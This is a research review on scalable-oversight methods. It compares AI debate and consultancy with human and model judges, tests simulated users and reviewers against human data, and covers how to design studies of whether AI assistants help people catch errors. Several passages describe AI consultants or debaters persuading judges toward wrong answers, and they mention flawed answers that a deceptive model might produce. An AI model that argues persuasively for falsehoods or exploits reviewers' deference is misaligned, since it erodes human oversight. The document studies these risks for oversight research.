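Findings about confidence did not carry over from model judges to people. People who judged debates were underconfident, while GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident, and was sometimes more than 98% sure of an answer that it reversed when the order was swapped. Among people who read debates without asking questions, discarding every judgement made with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. Nobody could have chosen that cut-off from the confidence of model judges.

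### Debates about facts

Debate helps much less reliably when the debaters have no information that the judge lacks. According to Carro and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues found in a study with only model judges that debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone unless the debaters had access to a text that the judge didn't. Debate could even reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. In another study with model judges, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate helped only if the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It made no difference on code and logic tasks where they were not better at this.

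These results don't show how people would do as judges, who usually know much less than the debaters about a technical subject. Carro and colleagues tested this with 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one is that it paid for research into such flights and lost interest after deciding they weren't viable. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words per side. Participants chose a statement, read one debate or took part in one consultancy, and then chose again.

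The study's 507 participants were spread over five experiments, only two of which compare debate with consultancy directly. The 92 people who read a debate went from 41.3% to 57.6% correct. The 80 people who questioned a consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The gain of 16 points is probably an overestimate. This group started unusually low for a choice between two statements, so some of the rise may be a return to normal. Two other groups also judged debates on their own before discussing them. One rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and the other from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither change was statistically significant. The average gain across the three groups is about 10 points. The final accuracies with debate and consultancy differ by about 9 points, which could also be due to chance with groups of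 this size.

The results for model judges look quite different. The table compares the 92 people with five models that had no instructions about what to believe. The last two columns are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
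| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |

Only GPT-5.2's gain was statistically significant, and Claude Sonnet 4's loss narrowly missed significance. Based on the change in accuracy alone, debate helps people and does little for models, which is how Carro and colleagues describe the result in their title.

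But the models started with far fewer wrong answers to correct and far more right answers to abandon. Four of the five corrected at least about as large a share of their wrong answers as people did, and abandoned a smaller share of their right ones. The fifth, Claude Sonnet 4, abandoned right answers at the same rate as people. It did worse mainly because it corrected fewer wrong answers and had so many right ones to abandon.

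Suppose a person started with 85 right answers out of 100 and then changed their mind at the same rates as people in this study. They would correct about 5 of their 15 wrong answers and abandon about 9 of their right ones, finishing with roughly 81 right. So people might also have got worse if they had started where Claude did. This calculation is rough, because the rate for abandoned answers rests on four people and the questions that a well-informed judge gets wrong are likely to be harder. But it shows that changing answers at the same rates can help or hurt a judge, depending on how many answers were right at the start.

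Carro and colleagues recognise that the models' high starting accuracy left little room for improvement. They suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but not too weak. Their data can't show whether this is true, because they did not vary the gap between judge and debaters while keeping everything else the same.

Another mismatch is that the human result is an average over 92 people, while each model's row describes a single judge that went through nearly 200 debates. The difference between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 is therefore more like a difference between two individuals, and the 92 people presumably also included some who would gain from debate and some who would lose. Each person judged only one debate, which kept one debate from influencing the next. The people in the hidden-story experiment, by contrast, were trained judges who went through dozens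 of debates, which may be one reason debate helped them more.

Three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, did much worse. They started at between 68% and 74% accuracy, closer to people than the larger models were, and lost between 10 and 25 points. Llama and Gemma lost accuracy largely because they favoured whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the debater with the true statement came first, and 42.4% of the time when that debater came second. People had very little bias of this kind in the hidden-story debates, so the small models' losses are a poor guide to whether debate would mislead people.

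Participants were right 57.6% of the time after reading a debate, again well below the AI-alone baseline. They would have been right 86% of the time if they had asked GPT-4o which statement was true and copied its answer.

### Giving a model a person's beliefs

Carro and colleagues also tried to make the models start out more like people. They told each model to hold a true general belief about the topic in half of the runs and a false one in the other half. For supersonic flight, the false belief is that nobody has built an aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. These instructions lowered the models' average accuracy before the debate to between 50% and 54%. With debate, GPT-4o gained 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10, while GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed.

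The averages now resembled those of people, but what lay behind them did not:

| Judge and starting belief | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People, true belief | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| People, false belief | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, true belief | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, false belief | 13.1% | 8.1% |

Debate seems to have moved people with a false belief considerably closer to the truth, although there were too few of them to confirm this for that group alone. Claude Sonnet 4 moved slightly further from the truth when it had a false belief. So did GPT-5.2, which fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, although it had gained the most of any model when it had no instructions.

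One likely reason is that people didn't hold their beliefs very firmly. They knew little about the topics, and their general belief matched their choice between the two specific statements only 67% of the time, compared with 87% for the models. Models instructed to hold a belief seem to be more consistent and harder to persuade than a typical participant.

Consultancy lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 92% to 75% when the model had a true belief, and raised it from 11% to 21% when it had a false one. The model appears to have moved towards whatever the consultant argued. Since the consultant was wrong half the time, the two changes largely cancelled out and average accuracy barely changed.

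In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied claims about COVID-19, a topic on which people have stronger views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about the pandemic and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge, for example, whether homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued one side or both, with access to relevant scientific sources, and the judges could ask questions.

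Over 448 sessions of each kind, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The final difference of 10 points came mostly from people with mainstream beliefs, whose final accuracy was 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy. For sceptics, it was about 5 points higher, which could be chance. When a person started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, the person ended up wrong in about half of the sessions.

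Rahman and colleagues then replaced the human judges with GPT-4o and gave it personas with the participants' age, gender, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs. With these personas, GPT-4o was right 77.3% of the time after a debate, and 78.5% of the time if the debaters also knew the persona. Without a persona, it was right 69.8% of the time, compared with 70.7% for the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B and 70.1% for people.

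The personas were copied from real participants, but they moved GPT-4o's accuracy about 8 points away from those participants' accuracy. This makes judges with personas worse substitutes for people in a test. The paper presents their higher accuracy as a sign that they could supervise advanced AI systems better than people, which may be true. The reported figures are accuracies after debate rather than uplifts, so they may partly reflect what GPT-4o had already learned about COVID-19 in training.

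Even a model that matches people's average accuracy may not be a good substitute for them, because it can decide individual debates differently. Rahman and colleagues reran the debates that people had judged and checked how often the model came to the same decision. GPT-4o without a persona had almost exactly the same accuracy as people, but agreed with them only 67.9% of the time. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, would agree 58% of the time. Adding a persona didn't improve agreement. In consultancies, GPT-4o without a persona agreed with people 52.2% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would, and adding a persona raised this to 64.7%.

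### Which results carry over to people

Model judges are most useful for deciding which of two methods is better. People were more accurate after debate than after consultancy in all three studies, and so were the model judges in two of them. In the third, Carro and colleagues tested only one model with consultancy, Claude Sonnet 4. Its accuracy fell about 6 points with debate and 8 with consultancy, roughly a tie.

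The models were much worse at predicting how far ahead debate would be. This table gives debate's lead in final accuracy:

| Subject of the debates | Lead with people | Lead with a model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden stories | 10 points | 22 points |
| COVID-19 claims | 10 points | 19 points (Qwen2.5 7B) |
| Science and technology | 9 points | 2 points (Claude Sonnet 4) |

The leads measured with human judges are probably similar partly by coincidence, since the studies used different debaters and topics, and the last lead could be due to chance. But the leads measured with model judges ranged from a near tie to more than twice the human one, and they were not consistently too high or too low, so researchers can't correct them by scaling them down.

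Whether tests with model judges correctly predict that debate will help people at all depends on what the judges know. When the answer was in a story that neither people nor models could read, debate helped both a lot. When the debates were about facts, people improved on average, but only some of the models did. A simple precaution is to have some people and the model judges answer the questions without help before the test. If people get about half of them right and the model gets 85%, the model's gain or loss from debate does not predict people's.

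Results about the number of judges don't carry over well between models and people either. In the hidden-story debates, combining several people's answers and weighting them by confidence raised accuracy from 88% to at least 95%. Asking GPT-4-Turbo three times and taking the majority answer added 4 points. Carro and colleagues sorted their participants into groups of three after the experiment, and confidence-weighted voting within the groups raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. The same kind of voting did not significantly improve accuracy for panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them is a poor simulation of adding more people.

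Letting judges discuss the debate also affected people and models differently. Discussion did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. It raised the accuracy of panels of seven varied models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but significantly lowered the accuracy of panels of three identical models that had to reach a consensus.

Debate beat consultancy, but it might not beat an ordinary assistant, which is right far more often than these consultants were. The model judges also seem to have resembled people less in consultancies than in debates. They gained much less than people did from a consultant in the hidden-story experiment, and their decisions on COVID-19 claims in consultancies matched people's no more often than chance unless they were given a persona. A simulated reviewer that gives sensible results for debate could therefore be a very poor guide to how people respond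 to a single AI's advice.

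## Checking a simulated reviewer against human behaviour

A simulated reviewer can be a good substitute for people in one study and a poor one in the next, so researchers have to check it against human data from the kind of study they plan to run. The check has four steps:

1. Name the quantity that the simulated reviewer must reproduce. This may be the reviewers' accuracy, the uplift from an assistant, or the ranking of several assistants.
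2. Collect decisions from people and from the simulated reviewer on the same items with the same assistants, and run the same analysis on both.
3. Compare the simulated reviewer's error with that of a trivial rule, such as "every assistant helps equally", and with the error of a second group of people.
4. Repeat the comparison on assistants that nobody used when choosing the model, writing its prompt or fine-tuning it.

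Suppose people get 60% of items right alone and 70%, 66% and 62% with assistants A, B and C. A simulated reviewer that gets 80% alone and 90%, 86% and 82% with the assistants overstates accuracy by 20 points each time but gets every uplift right. Another that gets 60% alone and 90%, 78% and 66% with the assistants triples every uplift but still ranks them correctly. Either would do for choosing between A and B, which only requires the ranking. Only the first would help a team decide whether A is worth its price, because that depends on the size of the uplift. Neither would show how many errors will get past the team's reviewers, because that depends on their actual accuracy with the assistant.

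The acceptable error also depends on the decision the simulation is meant to inform. If a simulated reviewer's estimates of uplift are typically off by 8 points, they can't show whether an assistant adds 5 points or nothing.

### Using an AI's answer or looking it up

A replication of an experiment called Rel-A.I. shows why the trivial rules are needed. The original, published in 2025, gave 50 people questions on college mathematics, abstract algebra, philosophy, world religion and law. They saw only the beginning of an AI's answer, worded with strong, moderate or weak confidence, and decided whether to use the AI's answer or look up the answer themselves.

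Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, gave the same 90 questions to language models and compared the results with the 15 published rates of reliance, one for each combination of subject and confidence. In their main test, the probability test, they asked four open models to choose between options A and B and recorded the probability each model gave to the option of using the answer. They ran every question with the options in both orders and averaged the two probabilities.

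They measured two kinds of error. The error in rates is the average gap between the model's reliance and people's. The error in domain effects concerns differences between subjects at the same level of confidence. After strong wording, for example, people used the AI's answer 90.1% of the time in college mathematics and 83.3% of the time in law, a domain effect of 6.8 points. The table gives both errors in percentage points:

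| | Error in rates | Error in domain effects |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 22.5 | 8.3 |
| Qwen 72B | 30.9 | 19.6 |
| Rule that subject makes no difference | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Second human sample (estimate) | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Mistral Small had the lowest error of the four models on both measures. It was still worse at predicting domain effects than the assumption that there aren't any, which anyone could make without running a model. (The rule's 3.2 for rates is less impressive, because the rule takes people's average for each level of confidence from the data it is then scored on.)

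The domain effects are a weak test, however. A second human sample would miss them by an estimated 3.5 points, not much less than the 4.6-point miss from assuming they are all zero. Wang and Hu estimate that only eight of the 30 differences between subjects are clearly more than chance. Data this noisy can expose a bad simulated reviewer but could hardly confirm a good one. The 3.5 is rough because the individual decisions were never released, so the researchers had to assume that each person's decisions were independent of each other.

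The effect of the wording is much more certain. People used the AI's answer about 77 points more often after strong wording than after weak wording. The difference was less than half as large for Mistral Small (about 32 points) and Qwen 72B (about 35 points).

Qwen 72B nevertheless had a rank correlation of 0.87 with people across the 15 rates. A rank correlation compares only the order of two sets of numbers. It is 1 if the orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Six of the 15 rates show how the order can be nearly right when the numbers are far off:

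| Subject and wording | People | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|
| College mathematics, strong | 90.1% | 55.2% |
| College mathematics, moderate | 58.5% | 48.8% |
| College mathematics, weak | 14.6% | 0.9% |
| Law, strong | 83.3% | 1.8% |
| Law, moderate | 49.6% | 0.3% |
| Law, weak | 7.3% | 0.0% |

In law, Qwen 72B almost never used the answer, however confident the wording. Its rates of 1.8%, 0.3% and 0.0% are far from people's 83.3%, 49.6% and 7.3%, but they are in the same order, so these errors barely affect the rank correlation. The rule that ignores subjects has a rank correlation of 0.94, so Qwen 72B's 0.87 mostly reflects that it, like people, relied less on less confident answers. A researcher who chose a model by rank correlation would also have passed over Mistral Small, which had a slightly lower correlation (0.84) but much smaller errors.

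Other results from the same study show that checking the wrong quantity can be misleading. In a second test, four smaller models had to write out their decision. The smallest, Qwen 0.5B, looked up every answer, so it showed no domain effects. Yet its error in domain effects was only 4.6 points, compared with 10 to 12 points for the other three models. Giving the models personas with different habits of checking answers reduced Phi 3.5 mini's error in rates from 37.8 to 20.0 points, but raised its error in domain effects from 10.3 to 17.2 points.

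An average can also hide how a model responds. Wang and Hu kept each question the same and changed the specialty printed next to the AI's name. Across all the questions, labelling the AI a mathematics specialist instead of a law specialist made almost no difference to Mistral Small's reliance on it after strong wording. But when the label matched the subject of the question, reliance rose by 13.3 points on average. There are no human data to show whether people react the same way.

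This is one experiment, and it tested no leading models. The researchers also had to reconstruct which wording went with which question. People can be right or wrong to use an AI's answer, so even a perfect match would not have shown that a model reproduces uplift.

### The right direction and the wrong size

A more capable model did better in Hoq and Weninger (2026), *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*. The human data came from 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. For 244 of them, each headline had an AI-generated credibility label, such as "Inaccurate" or "Somewhat Accurate". For each human rating, the researchers wrote a prompt containing the person's political affiliation, any other details they had about the person, the headline and its label if it had one. GPT-5.2 and two small open models then rated the headlines from these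 prompts, and the researchers ran the same statistical analysis on the human ratings and each model's ratings.

They report the size of the label's effect as *partial eta squared*, which is the variation in ratings that the label accounts for, divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. A value of .003 means that the label accounts for 0.3% of this sum.

| Who gave the ratings | Effect of the labels (partial eta squared) |
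|---|---|
| People | .003 |
| GPT-5.2 | .002 |
| Gemma 2 9B | .001 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | .168 |

The labels raised ratings on average in all three models, as they did in people. A check of only direction and statistical significance would have passed all three, including Llama, whose effect was 56 times the human one. People also rated headlines that favoured their own side about half a point higher than those that favoured the other. GPT-5.2 reproduced most of this gap, Gemma about a third of it, and Llama none.

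Partial eta squared isn't ideal for comparing people with models, because it depends on how much the ratings vary for other reasons. If a model gives nearly the same rating whatever persona it has, little variation is left unexplained, so a modest shift in ratings can produce a large value. This may account for some of Llama's excess. Comparing the shift in rating points as well would be safer.

The experiment measured changes in belief, which may not be improvements in judgement. For example, a label that raises every rating by a point makes people more accurate about true headlines but less accurate about false ones. GPT-5.2's close match is therefore encouraging for simulating how far an AI's verdict shifts people's beliefs, but it doesn't show whether the model would reproduce any improvement in their judgement.

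Simulations can also show effects where people show none. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat 156 published experiments with language models. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people, depending on the model. A simulated reviewer with the same tendency would make most assistants look helpful. Researchers can detect this only if the human data include assistants that didn't help.

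Uplift depends heavily on whether reviewers resist the assistant mainly when it is wrong. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) used a language model to write the user's next message in real chatbot conversations where the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user said. When the assistant challenged the user, 19% of the real users who replied pushed back if the assistant was judged correct, and 24% did if it was judged wrong. For a GPT-based simulated user, the figures were 21% and 49% respectively.

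If a simulated reviewer behaved like this, it would reject bad advice about twice as often as people do, and a test using it would underestimate over-reliance. This simulated user also pushed back equally often whether the assistant had challenged or endorsed its position, while real users pushed back more after a challenge. Three other simulated users, one based on GPT and two on Claude, were close to real users in how they responded to challenges and endorsements, so only some simulators have this fault and researchers need to test each one.

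### Simulated users in conversation

In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) report the best-known positive result for simulation in longer conversations. They collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine AI assistants. In each conversation, one person worked with one assistant on a mathematics problem or a document, then rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o played the user in simulated versions of these conversations, and a language model rated the assistants.

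With a simple prompt, simulated users were too polite and wordy. The researchers then gave GPT-4o a profile of each person, including how long their messages were and how they gave feedback. The best profiles raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, while one with a person cost more than $5.

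The correlation of 0.70 for documents could mean little more than that the simulation rated two weak assistants below the rest. Dou and colleagues calculated it over 27 groups, one for each combination of assistant and type of document. People gave all the assistants similar ratings except for the two Phi-3 models, which account for six of the groups. If those six had the lowest human ratings, a rule that put them at the bottom and treated the other 21 as equal would have a rank correlation of about 0.72 with the human ratings.

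This objection applies less directly to mathematics, where the 27 groups combine nine assistants with three levels of difficulty. But if both people and simulated users gave lower ratings on harder problems, that alone would produce some correlation. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, found that language models seemed to predict people's answers fairly well in four collections of survey and experimental data, but that predicting the average human answer to each question was more accurate in all four. A simulated reviewer could likewise seem to match people just because both find the same items hard. It is better to correlate simulated and human uplift on each item than simulated and human accuracy.

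The profiles in SimulatorArena may also give the simulated users hints about the tutor, because GPT-4o extracted the profiles from the same conversations that these users were meant to reproduce. For example, if a person repeatedly had to ask a bad tutor for clarification, their profile might mention frequent requests for clarification. SimulatorArena then used its best simulated users to rank 18 assistants, including GPT-5, but had human ratings for only nine.

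SimulatorArena measures how people rate an assistant. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) measures whether conversations succeed, which is closer to measuring a reviewer's accuracy. Participants acted as customers who asked an AI agent to change or return orders in an online shop, using tasks from a test called τ-bench. The agent was GPT-4o throughout. The researchers chose 18 tasks based on how often the agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer, with three tasks at each possible success rate from 0% to 100%.

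The simulated success rate was therefore 50% overall, and the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with participants in the United States. The gap was only about 5 points because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated customer, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Across the six levels of difficulty, the average error was 15.1 points.

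Part of this error comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent that succeeds at a task 13% of the time has about a 50% chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the "0%" tasks were probably easier than 0% implies. Each simulated rate is also based on only 15 conversations. But neither problem easily explains why people did so much worse on the moderately difficult tasks.

The error also differed between groups, at 11.7 points for American participants who spoke Standard American English and 20.3 for those who spoke African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded less often with the second group (39.4% compared with 50.6%). Researchers who have checked a simulated reviewer against one group of reviewers may therefore need to check it again before using it in place of another group.

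The agent's success rate also depended on which model simulated the customer. On all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If two teams test their assistants with different simulated reviewers, a difference of this size in their results may have nothing to do with the assistants.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared groups of people with each other, which *Lost in Simulation* did not do. They ran all 165 τ-bench tasks with three separate groups, 451 people in total. Success rates at the same level of difficulty differed between human groups by about 8 points on average. The gap between people and a simulated customer was only slightly larger, at 9.6 points, when GPT-4o simulated the customer, but it reached 22 points with a small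 model fine-tuned to behave like a human.

The simulated customers resembled people less in how they behaved. They cooperated too readily, gave all their information at the start and tended to change course without objecting when the agent made a mistake. They also rated the agent too highly. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic, so a simulator that uses a better model still needs a new check. GPT-4o's good result on success rates wouldn't justify using it to study how reviewers challenge an assistant's errors.

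### Simulation as a screening test

Researchers can ask less of a simulation if people will test whatever it selects. Hullman and colleagues call this "simulate-then-validate" and contrast it with "validate-then-simulate", where researchers match a simulation to people in one setting and then trust it in another. They argue that a match in one setting can't rule out systematic errors in the next, so they consider the second approach unsuitable for confirming a hypothesis. (Simulated data can also contribute to a final estimate if researchers correct them statistically with human data.)

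Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, provide an early case in which screening worked. Their method, SimEvals, helps researchers choose which explanations of a machine-learning model to test with people. For each type of explanation, they trained a program on the same information that participants would see, then measured how often it answered new questions correctly. They compared the programs with people on three tasks. The table shows the uplift from the best explanation, calculated from their results:

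| Task | Best explanation | Uplift for the program | Uplift for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | LIME | 11 points | 11 points |
| Predict whether raising one input would raise the output | LIME | 39 points | 21 points |
| Detect a fault in the training data | SHAP | 33 points | 27 points |

LIME and SHAP both score how much each input contributed to a model's output. In each task, the programs and people did best with the same explanation, though in the third task a method called GAM was about as good as SHAP for both. The programs were close to 100% accurate with these explanations, while people got between 67% and 82% right, so the programs' accuracy would have been useless for predicting people's.

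Small differences in the program's results didn't appear in people's results either. On the second task, the program was about 5 points more accurate with SHAP than with no explanation, while people were about 7 points less accurate. Neither difference was reliable. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to use only the large differences.

As with an oracle reviewer, a high score from a simulated reviewer doesn't show that people would use the information equally well, so a low score is more informative. The evidence also covers only two to four options per task, with 20 people for each option in the two experiments that the researchers ran themselves. A team that screens assistants this way could test one or two low-scoring ones with people, along with the best. Otherwise it won't find out whether the screening discards assistants that would have helped.

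### How many assistants a ranking needs

A simulated reviewer can rank a few assistants correctly by luck. Three assistants can be put in six different orders, so a random order matches the human one perfectly one time in six. With four assistants there are 24 orders, and the chance is one in 24. The last column of this table also allows for a single mistake, in which two assistants next to each other have swapped places:

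| Assistants | Possible orders | Chance of a perfect match | Chance of at most one such swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 16.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 24 | 4.2% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 120 | 0.8% | 4.2% |
| 6 | 720 | 0.1% | 0.8% |

With four assistants, the simulated reviewer's ranking meets the usual 5% standard only if it matches the human ranking perfectly, while with five it can contain one swap. Researchers need more assistants in practice because this calculation treats the human ranking as certain. A second human study could easily reverse two assistants that differed by one point in the first. Including one terrible assistant makes the human ranking clearer but also makes the test easier to pass, as the Phi-3 models may have done in SimulatorArena. The best choice is a range of assistants that differ about as much as those the team will eventually choose between.

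Adding participants does not make up for comparing too few assistants. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), 45 people each worked with three assistants in a simulated kitchen and ranked them. The researchers cite the agreement between these rankings and their automatic scores to support the scores. With 45 people, the human order may be quite reliable, but a random order of three assistants would still match it one time in six.

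*PRISM-X* (2026) describes a design in which each participant talks to four models and ranks them, and a simulated user with that participant's profile ranks them too. In one version, the simulated user reads the participant's conversations. In the other, it has its own conversations with the models. If its rankings match people's only in the first version, the problem is probably how it converses. If they match in neither, the problem is probably how it judges. This design produces many individual rankings to compare, but they all cover the same four models, so a good match would not show that the simulation could rank a fifth model correctly.

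The best test of a simulated reviewer is whether it matches human behaviour with new assistants, particularly if developers used it in training. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compares assistants trained with different simulated users by asking people which they preferred. The assistants performed less well with people, and with unfamiliar simulated users, than with the simulated user they had trained with. A team should therefore avoid scoring an assistant with the simulated reviewer it was trained with.

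No published study appears to have compared simulated and human uplift across many assistants. SimEvals compared a few explanations, the debate studies compared two ways of arguing, and the larger comparisons of assistants used ratings or preferences.

The closest existing work is *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which measured how much AI assistance helped people answer 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People answered some questions alone and others while chatting with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B. A simple baseline, which predicts people's improvement on a question from the assistant's own accuracy on it, did poorly, with a correlation of only 0.26 or 0.27. It also exaggerated the difference between the assistants. GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama on its own, but people who used it were only 5 to 9 points more accurate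 than those who used Llama.

Chang and colleagues then fine-tuned a simulated user on part of these data. On questions left out of the tuning, this raised the correlation between simulated and human accuracy with an assistant by 0.22 to 0.26. This is good evidence that human data can improve a simulation, but accuracy with an assistant partly reflects how hard each question is. The new questions also came with the same two assistants, and a simulation that ranked two assistants at random would get the order right half the time.

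## Choosing the test items and the comparison conditions

Measuring uplift still requires a study with people, and the result depends heavily on choices researchers make beforehand. The same assistant can look useful or useless depending on which test items they choose, how often the assistant is wrong about those items, and what they compare it with.

### Items with a known answer

Researchers have to know the right answer to every item without the reviewers knowing it. They usually arrange this in one of three ways, each of which makes the job different from real review:

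| Method | Why reviewers don't know the answer | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | They can't read the text that contains it, or don't have time to | Reviewers lack information, not expertise |
| Expert marking | They don't have the experts' training | Researchers drop items that experts find ambiguous |
| Inserted errors | They don't know where the error is, or whether there is one | Planted errors may not resemble real ones |

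The stories that Khan and colleagues used for their debates are an example of hidden text. Bowman and colleagues used a time limit instead. Their participants had five minutes to answer a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words, which would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants could ask a chat assistant for a quotation and then look for it in the story. This check is quick and nearly conclusive, but reviewers of technical work often have no equivalent.

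When experts mark the answers, the test can keep the difficulty that matters most in practice, the reviewer's limited knowledge of the subject. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets on subjects that include medicine, mathematics, programming and Lojban, an invented language that few people know. Each contains long answers to difficult questions, labelled as sound or flawed, and most of the flawed answers come with a note of where the error is or what is wrong. For surgery, experts checked 220 model-written answers sentence by sentence, nearly 2,400 sentences in all.

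If researchers know where the error is, they can check whether a reviewer rejected an answer for the right reason. When Recchia and colleagues tested language models on graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling sound answers from flawed ones, but worse at saying what the error was. The same could happen with people. If an assistant helps people reject more flawed answers but not find more of the actual errors, they may be reacting to something superficial that won't be present in other flawed answers.

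The main weakness of expert marking is that experts disagree. In one of the medical datasets, an answer counted as reliable only if experts had confirmed that the question and its answer choices were unambiguous, and 97 of 319 answers did not qualify. Neither did 72 of the 192 Lojban answers. A study that uses only the reliable items leaves out a kind of case that real reviewers have to deal with. Even on the reliable medical items, a clinician working alone named the same error as the answer key in just 34% of the flawed answers, compared with 80% for the best model. A low score for finding "the" error may therefore be due as much to the answer key as to the reviewer.

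In two of the datasets, some or all of the errors are inserted. Experts wrote flawed answers to science questions, and a language model wrote flawed solutions to mathematics problems, which people then reviewed. Inserting errors gives researchers as many sound answers as flawed ones, but Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of errors may differ from what a deceptive model would produce. The inserted bugs in the CriticGPT study had the same limitation.

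Datasets of this kind also become less useful as assistants improve, because a newer assistant may judge nearly all the flawed answers correctly and make too few mistakes to test whether reviewers can catch them. The models tested in FindTheFlaws date from 2025 or earlier, and the best of them already matched or beat the estimates of expert performance on most of the datasets. A team considering such a dataset should first run its own assistant on it and count the mistakes.

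If reviewers can search the web, researchers have to stop them from finding the answer key. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025, *Confirmation bias*) ran an experiment in which people did their own online research. They had exam questions reworded so that pasting one into a search engine would not bring up the answer, and an expert wrote the Lojban questions from scratch. They also made A and B the right answer equally often, both among the questions the AI got right and among those it got wrong, so that favoring one letter wouldn't help anyone.

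### How often the assistant is wrong

If an assistant is right on 75% of the items, a reviewer who copies every verdict scores 75%. If researchers tell it which side to argue and make it wrong half the time, the same reviewer scores 50%. Suppose a more careful reviewer ends up right on 80% of the items where the assistant is right and on 40% of those where it is wrong. Their overall score depends on the mix:

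| Items on which the assistant is right | Careful reviewer | Someone who always defers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 70% | 75% |
| 95% | 78% | 95% |

The careful reviewer behaves the same way in every row, but scores 10 points higher than deference in the first row and 17 points lower in the last.

If researchers assign sides evenly, they learn as much about the items on which the assistant is wrong as about the others, and nobody can score above 50% just by copying its answers. But this design can't show how people treat an assistant they expect to be right, as they usually do at work. The wrong arguments may also be unrealistic. As Recchia and colleagues point out, a model trained to be truthful may argue poorly for a wrong answer when told to. It may defend its own mistakes more convincingly.

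Letting the assistant choose its own answer gives reviewers a realistic temptation to defer, but even a large improvement in catching errors then hardly changes overall accuracy. If the assistant were right 75% of the time and a new aid helped reviewers catch 50% of its mistakes instead of 25%, overall accuracy would rise by only about 6 points.

If a team's assistant is wrong on 2% of items in real use, the team would need a very large sample to see many mistakes. It can instead include extra items that the assistant gets wrong, then reweight the results to match the real error rate. But reviewers would probably treat the assistant differently if it were wrong less often, because their view of it should affect how much evidence they need before they overrule it, and reweighting doesn't account for this.

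This effect is easy to calculate for a question with two possible answers. If the assistant is right with probability *r*, the odds in its favour are *r* to 1 − *r*. A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should reject its answer only when the other evidence favours the alternative by more than those odds. When *r* is 50%, any evidence against the assistant is enough. At 75%, the evidence has to favour the alternative by more than 3 to 1, and at 95% by more than 19 to 1.

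Suppose the assistant in a study is right 75% of the time, but a participant thinks it is right 95% of the time. That participant will accept too many wrong answers even if they weigh the evidence perfectly. Researchers who don't know what the participant believed might blame careless checking or overly persuasive explanations from the assistant.

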